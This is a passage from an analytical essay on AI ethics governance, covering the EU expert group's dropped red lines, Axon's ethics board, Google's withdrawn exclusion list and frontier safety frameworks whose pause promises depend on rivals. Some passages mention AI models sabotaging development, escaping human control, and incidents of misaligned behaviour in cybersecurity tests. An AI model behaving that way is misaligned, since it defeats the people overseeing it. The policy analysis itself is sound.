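Developers can't leave out harms such as unemployment on the assumption that informed people consider them trivial, because experts mostly don't. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the harm from 24 types of risk over five years. Even with practical countermeasures in place, the experts gave five of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those five included environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The estimates are rough. For example, $100 billion is small beside the world's total wages, so job losses could count as a catastrophe far more easily than a failure that kills people.

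A harm may also be left out because it is hard to measure. If 500 people lose their jobs in the year after a company buys an AI system, nobody can be sure how many would have lost them anyway. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for some gaps, including privacy and moderation work, where they say reliable methods are lacking. They reject it for environmental costs, because developers once reported those and then stopped. The explanation seems too generous for moderation work. It is difficult to work out how the job affects someone's mental health, but a company can find out how many moderators it pays and what they earn. Outsiders have begun to collect information without the companies' help. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) asked data workers in Kenya about their jobs, including their exposure to graphic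 material. Difficulty of measurement also can't explain why a guideline doesn't mention a harm at all, because mentioning it requires no data.

Sometimes another law or document covers a harm that an ethics framework leaves out. Labour law governs moderators' working conditions, planning authorities decide where data centres go, and a company may publish its electricity use in an annual sustainability report. Leaving the harm out is reasonable if the other process can affect the decision to deploy. A planning authority can refuse a data centre, but it can't consider whether the chatbot running inside is worth the electricity. An annual total for a whole company doesn't show how much one model used. A company can therefore record a harm without the people who approve the product ever seeing it.

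Each of these explanations is testable. If measurement is the obstacle, companies should start reporting a harm soon after a good method of measuring it appears. If other laws are the reason, a company's list should be longer in countries without those laws. If reputation is the reason, the list should change with the political climate, as one interviewee described.

A small experiment could test whether a design-only remit changes which harms reviewers list. Two similar groups would review the same proposal, one allowed only to recommend changes and the other also allowed to reject the system. If their lists match, the remit probably doesn't filter out harms, at least for that kind of product. If the group that can reject the system writes more about surveillance and jobs, the difference comes from the remit, since both groups face the same laws and the same difficulties with measurement.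 Neither Hagendorff nor Schiff and colleagues could separate these causes, because they had only the finished documents.

Frontier safety frameworks come closest to a natural version of this experiment, because they allow for holding a model back and cover harms that grow as the model improves, such as help with biological weapons. So companies can list and measure harms that come from a system working well, at least when the harms are catastrophic. It is less clear whether companies listed these harms because they could hold a model back. They may have allowed for holding it back because the harms were so grave.

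Even the experiment with two groups would not show why a company gives its reviewers such a narrow remit. The company may believe that a rival will launch the product anyway, or it may have promised the product to customers. To find out why, researchers would need records of launch decisions, including cases where staff had already measured a harm that no redesign could reduce. If managers in those cases compared launching with not launching and decided that the benefits were greater, they did consider whether to launch, even if they judged badly. If they discussed only how to present the figures, better measurement would not have changed the decision.

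## Who can say no: drafting committees, ethics boards and staff

Reviewers may list a harm, measure it well and conclude that nobody should build the system. The effect of that conclusion depends on who else has to agree. People with more power can delete it from the text, or leave it in and go ahead anyway.

### The European Union's expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, and asked it to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, took on the job of defining red lines. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that Metzinger and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in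 China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

The group published its guidelines in April 2019 without the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". WIRED's *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2019) reports that the December 2018 draft had already presented the proposed red lines as examples of "critical concerns". This change kept the topics but let a company weigh a concern, document it and carry on, where a red line would have required it to stop.

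Metzinger blames the industry members. In EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), he quotes them as saying, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair and a former Nokia executive, then told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in particular had played down the risks of AI and got the term "red lines" removed.

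Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment on this to Klöver and Fanta, but she told WIRED that the group's work had been balanced and had not favored industry. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued the day the guidelines came out, she praised the group's diversity and said its members had worked hard to find consensus. Microsoft had no seat in the group but belonged to her association. Cornelia Kutterer, Microsoft's head of EU government affairs, commented on the draft that the group had "taken the right approach" in raising concerns rather than setting red lines.

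One possible reason for that preference is that a few people drafting at speed may well put a line in the wrong place. A ban on automatic face identification, for example, would also cover a search for a missing child. That justifies redrafting a particular line, but not dropping the whole category, as the group did.

Outsiders cannot check the account of the ultimatum because the meeting transcripts are not public. Metzinger and Pachl both lost the argument, so they may have described it unkindly. Still, the text did change as they describe, and Microsoft welcomed the change.

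How did industry get its way without a majority? Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four philosophers among them. Klöver and Fanta added the lobbying associations to the companies and got 26, exactly half. (Other counts differ a little because people left and others replaced them. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, put the final membership at 50, of whom 23 came from industry. He defended the number on the ground that the group also had to advise on investment, and so needed companies of different sizes from different sectors.)

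The group's timetable shows that it was aiming for consensus, which means a passage stays in the text only if every member can live with it. So any bloc that is prepared to walk out can have a passage deleted, even if it has far fewer than half the members. Members who want to keep the passage can threaten to walk out too, but if both sides follow through, there is no document. A refusal is therefore harder to get into a consensus text than to keep out, even when most members favour it.

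This can happen without commercial motives. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become independent of human control or develop consciousness. Metzinger conceded that this was very unlikely but didn't think the group should ignore it. The section was cut to a footnote, which recorded that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

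EUobserver points out that Floridi's laboratory at Oxford had funding from Google and Microsoft, and that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with similar ties. Floridi replied that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom". Funding seems a poor explanation here, since many academics with no such ties also regarded conscious machines as a distraction in 2019.

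Industry didn't win every argument. When Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the document, the other members refused. One of them, Sabine Köszegi, told EUobserver that there was nothing wrong with the guidelines, but that Google's practices were "not okay".

Palladino's *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet* gives a more favourable picture of the group. He collected what 40 of the 52 members had written or said about AI, where possible before they joined, and mapped which ideas they shared. He found that members from business and civil society had a common commitment to fundamental rights. They clearly differed only on regulation, with business members warning against heavy-handed rules and civil society members wanting new laws. This is compatible with Metzinger's account, because people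 can all endorse fundamental rights and still disagree about whether any use of AI should be ruled out.

The finished guidelines did leave one way to refuse deployment. Metzinger points out in his slides that there can be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off. The published text accepts this and advises that in such a case the system should not go ahead "in that form". So the guidelines don't quite assume deployment. But the company has to reach that conclusion itself, about its own product, and the words "in that form" suggest that it can come back with another version.

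In an op-ed quoted in Haggstrom's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom, who had worked with him on passages that the group didn't use, shared his disappointment.

The red lines returned in the same group's second document, in June 2019, which recommended a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals and asked for a discussion with stakeholders to define red lines, as ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* records. (Dignum co-founded ALLAI.) The digital rights group Access Now, which had a seat on the group, welcomed this in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, but complained that the document's overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use. *Artificial Intelligence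 Governance and Ethics* (2019) still judged the earlier omission of red lines significant.

The documents differ because the guidelines were for people who build and use AI, and the recommendations were for the Commission. The group was willing to tell legislators that some uses might need to be banned, but not to tell companies the same in a voluntary text. The EU later prohibited several uses of AI by law.

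### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which supplies police equipment, had an AI ethics board that could advise the company but not overrule it. In its first report, in 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, largely because the technology was not yet reliable enough to justify its use. Axon agreed to hold off.

Members later counted this among their achievements. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media, and with Axon's support for laws on licence-plate readers. Members valued being able to see what police suppliers were planning, since they could then warn the public and legislators. On other occasions, Axon had rejected their advice.

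The arrangement broke down over a proposal to fit Tasers to drones. The board spent more than a year on it, and in May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police could use the drone only when they might otherwise fire a gun. Members knew that Axon could overrule them, so they also insisted on the controls a responsible pilot would need. That was prudent, but it also meant that people who had voted no were helping to write the terms on which the company could proceed. Advisory boards are always under this pressure, and better conditions make it easier for the company to go ahead.

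Shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced on 2 June that it would develop Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, linked to live-streaming surveillance cameras. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use. Its members had pleaded with the company to pull back, and the announcement broke Axon's commitment to consult them. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, compared the drones to sprinklers that contain a fire. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned on 6 June.

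Axon halted the plan. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* also reports Smith's defence that the drone might save lives and that he wanted the idea included in public discussion of school safety. The resignations seem to have achieved more than the vote, although the announcement had also alarmed many others and nobody can separate the two effects. Resignation is a limited way to refuse because each member can do it only once.

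The former members later published their reasons for voting against the pilot. In the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, they describe Axon as still pushing for weapons of this kind. By September 2023 the company had bought a maker of military drones. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith called the test early-stage research, not a product launch.

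The board's advice on face recognition held for about six years. The form of the advice may be part of the reason it didn't last longer. When a board objects to a technology because it is unreliable, it gives the company a condition that engineers can meet. The members also had broader worries about surveillance, but by 2025 those who had resigned could raise them only from outside.

### Google's list of excluded applications

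At Google the refusal began with the staff. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. Dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports. Google did not renew the contract. In June it published seven principles, followed by a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". Google named four kinds:

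- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything designed for a purpose that breaks widely accepted principles of human rights or international law

The first entry on Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue always allowed the company to go ahead wherever it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The third depended on norms that Google did not identify. The entry on weapons was much firmer, though Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Its factors for judging other uses included whether the technology was "unique or more generally available", so a reviewer could already compare a product with what rivals were offering.

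Google's executives kept control of the company's list of AI principles. In 2019 the company announced an outside council to check its projects against the principles. Munn (2022) notes in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that the council would have had no power to veto or halt anything. Google cancelled the council about a week later after a public outcry.

On 4 February 2025 Google took the list down. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that this was weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google's post, *Responsible AI*, doesn't mention the list. It presents the change as an update and gives these reasons: billions of people now use AI, governments and standards bodies have published common frameworks, there is a global competition for AI leadership, and democracies should lead in AI.

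The last reason is a form of the replacement argument, with autocracies as the worse substitute, and it has some force for weapons. Someone who thinks democratic countries need well-equipped armed forces can reasonably object when their most capable companies refuse to help. It is much harder to see how the argument supports dropping the entry on surveillance, which excluded only surveillance that violated international norms. Google says in the same post that democracies should be guided by respect for human rights, and a democratic customer guided by that respect should have had little need for what the entry ruled out.

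Google still promises to "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The promise to weigh benefits against risks may matter more. In 2018 Google applied a similar test to its AI work, but it also had a list of applications, such as weapons, that it ruled out whatever their benefits. Without that list, the test covers those applications too. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) confirms that the revised principles still guide its work.

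In Google's defence, it had written in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned, and a company does better to openly withdraw a promise it no longer means to keep than to break it in secret. Because the old list was specific, reporters and campaigners could show exactly what had been removed, which they couldn't have done with a principle such as "be socially beneficial".

### Ethics staff and engineers

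Google's employees got a result in 2018 by acting together in public. Company ethics staff seldom work that way. They are usually a small team, and they deal with products that already have a launch date.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed staff responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies, whom they called "ethics owners". They found that ethics owners worked within the industry's ordinary beliefs, including faith in technical solutions and acceptance that the market limits what they can ask for on ethical grounds. One explained that a review process has to feel valuable to the teams going through it, because nobody makes them do it and they will skip it if it is merely an obstacle.

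For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people responsible for AI ethics in technology companies, who struggled to get ethics taken seriously where everything was organised around launching products. Suppose a reviewer finds a serious problem two weeks before a launch. The product team will be judged on whether it meets the date and on figures such as the number of users, none of which reflect the harm a delay would prevent. The reviewer is therefore asking colleagues to visibly miss their targets for a benefit that no one will be able to measure.

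Frequent reorganisations made this worse, since a reviewer who had spent months winning a manager's trust might have to start again with another. Raising a concern therefore became a personal risk, and a greater one for staff from marginalised groups. Their jobs were also insecure. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that by late 2023 large technology firms had recently dismissed or cut down their ethics teams.

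Ordinary engineers have similar difficulties. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents and many kinds of organisation. They let people name their own concerns instead of asking about set principles such as fairness. These concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and included military work and surveillance. Engineers often could not resolve them, because they couldn't afford to lose the job or because the organisation rewarded something else.

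Munn, by contrast, thinks that developers work in an "a-ethical" space where moral questions never come up. He cites interviews at five companies developing AI, in which every participant agreed that ethics was important but said that their development work took no account of it. Widder and colleagues, however, found plenty of engineers who had thought of these questions. Both may be right about different people. Companies should train engineers who don't notice moral problems, but those who notice and can't act need some protection when they refuse.

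In another experiment that Munn describes, researchers told one group of software developers and students to consider their profession's code of ethics. The group made much the same decisions as people who had not been told to, which suggests that the simplest kind of training has little effect.

These studies are limited as evidence of how often staff stop products. People who agree to an interview about ethics at work may be unusually frustrated, and none of the researchers set out to count the products that staff had delayed or ended. A reviewer who quietly talks a manager out of a bad idea leaves no record. The studies are better evidence about formal power. Companies could easily have required ethics reviewers' approval before a product launches, but the people interviewed mostly describe having to persuade.

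### Ethics washing and who should hold a veto

Metzinger calls what he thinks happened in Brussels "ethics washing", which he defines as organising and cultivating ethical debates *in order to* delay, avoid or replace regulation. Ethics washing is hard to prove because the definition depends on motive, but one can at least ask whether the debate had that effect.

There is some evidence that work on the guidelines delayed legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018, for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time. That suited members who saw little need for stricter laws. Yet the Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, and according to EUobserver it used five of the group's seven requirements. A delay of some months is much less than Metzinger's definition suggests. The Commission left out the requirement on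 environmental and social well-being because it was "too vague for a legal act". This was a real drawback of how the group had worked, since consensus often requires vague wording. A prohibition on scoring citizens would have been easier to turn into law.

Munn goes further than Metzinger and calls AI ethics principles useless, because they carry no penalties and companies can interpret them to fit existing plans. "Useless" is too strong, and "revocable" would be accurate. Axon sold no body cameras with face recognition for years after its board advised against them, and Google left its weapons pledge in its principles for more than six and a half years. Axon might have waited anyway, given how badly the technology performed in 2019. But campaigners can use six years to push for a ban, and a company that breaks a published promise has to answer questions that it would otherwise not face.

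One objection to giving the advisers a veto is that nobody elected them. Thiébault Weber, who represented European trade unions in the expert group, complained that industry dominated it and said that its work was "not a democratic process at all". Adding more philosophers would not have made the group more democratic. Metzinger told the European Parliament that AI needs binding rules with "the legitimacy of a full democratic process", so he and his opponents could agree that legislators should make the final decision on what to prohibit.

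This is a good argument against letting a committee of ethicists ban a technology for everyone, but a poor one against letting it recommend a ban, which is all that Metzinger and Bergmann were trying to do. Parliaments can't weigh advice that somebody removed before they saw it. The objection is also weaker inside a company, because nobody elected the executives either. Until there is a law, the choice at Axon is between a chief executive who answers to shareholders and an ethics board that answers to no one in particular. An executive can fairly say that he bears the consequences of a wrong decision, but people injured by a Taser drone would bear more of them.

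Several powers fall between advice and a veto. A company could promise to wait, say, ninety days after its board objects before launching, and to publish the objection on the first day. The executives would still decide, but customers, employees and legislators would have time to respond. Something like this happened by accident when Axon's board resigned. A drafting committee could take the even easier step of printing its disagreements. The EU group did so in a footnote on long-term risks. It could have added another to record that some members wanted certain uses of AI banned.

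## Company safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, an attempt to decide in advance when it would have to stop, whereas Axon's board and Google's petitioners had objected to projects already under way. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter ones as models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic promised to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

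Apart from an exception for emergencies, this promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic has since withdrawn it. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Under this policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model only in certain situations, and whether one has arisen depends on its competitors.

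### How the exception for rivals grew

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would consult governments first. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, said Anthropic might also lower its requirements if an ordinary competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

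The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole document as version 3.0, which does not make that promise and so no longer needs the exception for competitors that qualified it.

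Anthropic's reasoning goes like this:

1. The risk to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one of them pauses to improve its safeguards, others may carry on with weak ones.
3. The developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.
4. So a developer that pauses alone could leave the world less safe.

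This reasoning combines the replacement argument with the claim that a company which abstains will lose its influence. The first step is plainly true, and the collective action problem is real. The third step depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the company was when the pause began. A developer with a six-month lead that pauses for two months is still ahead. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because of a forecast, which is better than withdrawing it in the middle of a race, but nobody can yet check whether the forecast was right.

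When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it openly described what had and hadn't worked. The old policy had led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it had activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

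Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal to other companies and to governments, but this mostly didn't happen. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the American government had begun to prioritize competitiveness and growth.

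Anthropic's remaining reason was that one company might find the later safeguards impossible to build. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". This shows less than it seems to. The promise was to have the safeguards *or pause*, and a company that can't build the safeguards can still pause. The case for version 3.0 therefore rests on the claim that abstaining alone would do harm. (Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't help the case much either. Anthropic says that it added the safeguards anyway when it was unsure, which seems the right response.)

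Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He said it had been easy to get the mistaken impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not back out of its commitments.

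He is right that Anthropic was never bound by the policy, since its board could change it at any time. But readers had reason to think otherwise, because the company had called the policy a public commitment and given its warning about competitors little prominence. The timing also matters for judging whether a careful competitor will stay careful under pressure. By its own account, Anthropic had added the level 3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and it loosened the promise before the expensive part began.

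### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic now publishes two sets of measures side by side. One is what it plans to do regardless of anyone else, and the other is what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In shortened form they look like this:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon | Keep its level 3 safeguards, or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
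| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near the second-highest of RAND's five levels |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring, and the risk | Make a strong argument that its models won't do this |
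| Automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state or the company's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one itself |

For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard, though it won't guarantee this. In the other two rows, its plan falls short of its recommendation, most of all in the last row, where the plan lists activities but the recommendation requires the developer to be able to demonstrate a result. A company could complete every activity and still be unable to argue that its model was safe, in which case the 2023 policy would have required it to pause.

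Publishing the gap has some value because readers can see what Anthropic thinks adequate safety would take and how much less it is willing to promise. The company must also discuss in regular Risk Reports whether its models have crossed these thresholds and whether it meets the matching standard. Few of the ethics documents that Greene and colleagues or Hagendorff studied gave readers anything they could so easily use to criticise the organisation that wrote them.

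### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and deployment. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The appendix does not commit the company to delaying a model just because it could do the work of rare weapons experts.

In one situation, Anthropic has a clear lead. If it has such a model or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It no longer has to delay once it stops believing its lead is significant.

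The other is a field of careful competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, then it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does. (It also promises to make "a significant effort" to copy a rival's better safeguard when it could do so as cheaply, but not necessarily to delay for it.)

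Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, but only one rival can show that its model is safe. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no lead and its competitors are not all careful. Adding careful competitors would not change this as long as one was careless.

If two companies at the same stage both followed these rules, they could settle into either of two stable positions. If both have strong safeguards, each must keep up with the other. If neither does, neither has promised to wait, and each can correctly cite the other as its reason for not waiting. This is the same problem as that of the two companies that each count zero harm. A promise to pause if the others agreed to pause would offer a way out, but the appendix doesn't include one. The rules work better before anyone has a highly capable model. If Anthropic built one while every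 rival refrained, it would be in the lead and would have to make its argument for safety before continuing.

The burden of proof has also moved. Under the older policies, Anthropic had to hold back unless it could justify going ahead. Now a promise to hold back applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It admits that it will often lack enough information about them and will have to use its judgement. That is inevitable when rivals keep their work secret, but the missing information now mostly counts against any obligation to pause, when it would once have counted in favour of pausing.

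Much therefore depends on where the threshold for automated research lies. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Doubling is more demanding than it sounds because progress compounds. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to having nine times as much computing power, a year at double the rate is equivalent to two such years, or 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

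In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved for other reasons, but AI tools restored it. AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not be met because the total would be unchanged. The company says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. The amendment makes sense for that purpose, but the company's promises to delay depend on the same threshold, so it also makes it harder for them to take effect.

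Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It judged in its *System Card* (2026) that the models it released that September remained well below its human researchers and that their effect on the pace of its research was in line with existing trends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had extensive access to unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered earlier models. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Good-faith disagreement over a threshold like this could last a few months, as long as any delay that depended on it.

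These conditions may not be remote. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by the day its shares began trading in November.

Anthropic can pause without being obliged to. It clarified this in April, after readers had found version 3.0 unclear, and in the current text it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This statement of intent is useful, but it gives employees and critics nothing to enforce, because Anthropic could consider pausing, decide against it, and still have done what it said it would.

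### Risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose

The policy also allows Anthropic to use a *marginal risk analysis* to justify going ahead. It defines this as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

The definition depends heavily on the word "unavoidably", which fits a model that people have already downloaded but not a competitor's planned launch. Anthropic itself can't prevent that launch, but its own table has a separate column for what the whole industry could do, and by that standard much of the risk from other companies' models is avoidable. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by separating the risks in its analysis that would remain if every developer held back from those that wouldn't.

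Some of the risk from rivals may also come from how they respond to Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defends what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices that they see succeed. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

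Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, responds to this admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices, and that it draws others into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers the practices at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

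If rivals respond to Anthropic as strongly as Amodei thinks, it is odd to treat their behaviour as fixed when calculating marginal risk. Some might follow a pause, as they have followed other practices. The best reply is that companies copy practices that require little sacrifice. The hiring advantage from a better safety practice easily outweighs the burden of adopting it, while a long pause could lose a company its market. This is quite plausible for a pause of a year but less clear for one of a few weeks, and Anthropic would need to say which it means.

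The policy does limit how quietly the company can rely on its rivals. These are the main safeguards:

- Anthropic must state when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems.
- If it believes the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.
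- If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide.

Together these make it hard for Anthropic to obscure the total risk by comparing itself with its rivals. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons even uses a fixed baseline. The threshold is based on what a team could do with the model that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, where "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

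Requiring the trust's approval also gives it a veto, which Axon never gave its ethics board. The veto has two weaknesses. It applies only if someone judges that marginal risk played a major role, and the executives who approve ordinary reports are likely to make that judgement first. The board also approves changes to the policy, and Anthropic only has to consult the trust about them, so the board could remove the veto over the trust's objection.

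The public may also learn of Anthropic's reasoning only after the company has been using a model internally for weeks. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the risks are significantly greater.

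The policy also doesn't set a level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its rivals do. It requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and announced the new model's release in the same document. The release may have been reasonable, since the estimated risk was still low, but readers can't tell from the policy what finding would have prevented it.

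### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a narrower exception, similar to Anthropic's old footnote. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

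This keeps the burden of proof on the company that wants to relax its rules, which Anthropic's current policy mostly doesn't do. But the requirement that safeguards stay "more protective than the other developer's" gets weaker as the most careless competitor's safeguards do. If a rival released a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still meet the requirement. The only remaining limit would be OpenAI's judgement about overall risk, and OpenAI would be judging only how much risk it adds to a level the rival's model has already raised.

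Google DeepMind made its promises conditional a year before Anthropic did. Its February 2025 framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The warning leaves unclear how many others would have to do so, and how similar their safeguards would have to be. Anthropic's appendix is at least more specific about the evidence that would bind the company.

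The conditions in such a clause matter less if the rest of the framework requires little. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues separated what OpenAI's framework requires from what it encourages or allows. They found that it calls for evaluations of only a small minority of known AI risks, encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

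Their method works well for any ethics document, because fluent readers tend to read a company's "may" as "will". But it can't show how a company uses the discretion it has given itself. An executive who is allowed to release a dangerous model can also decline to, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held something back.

### What the companies held back in 2026

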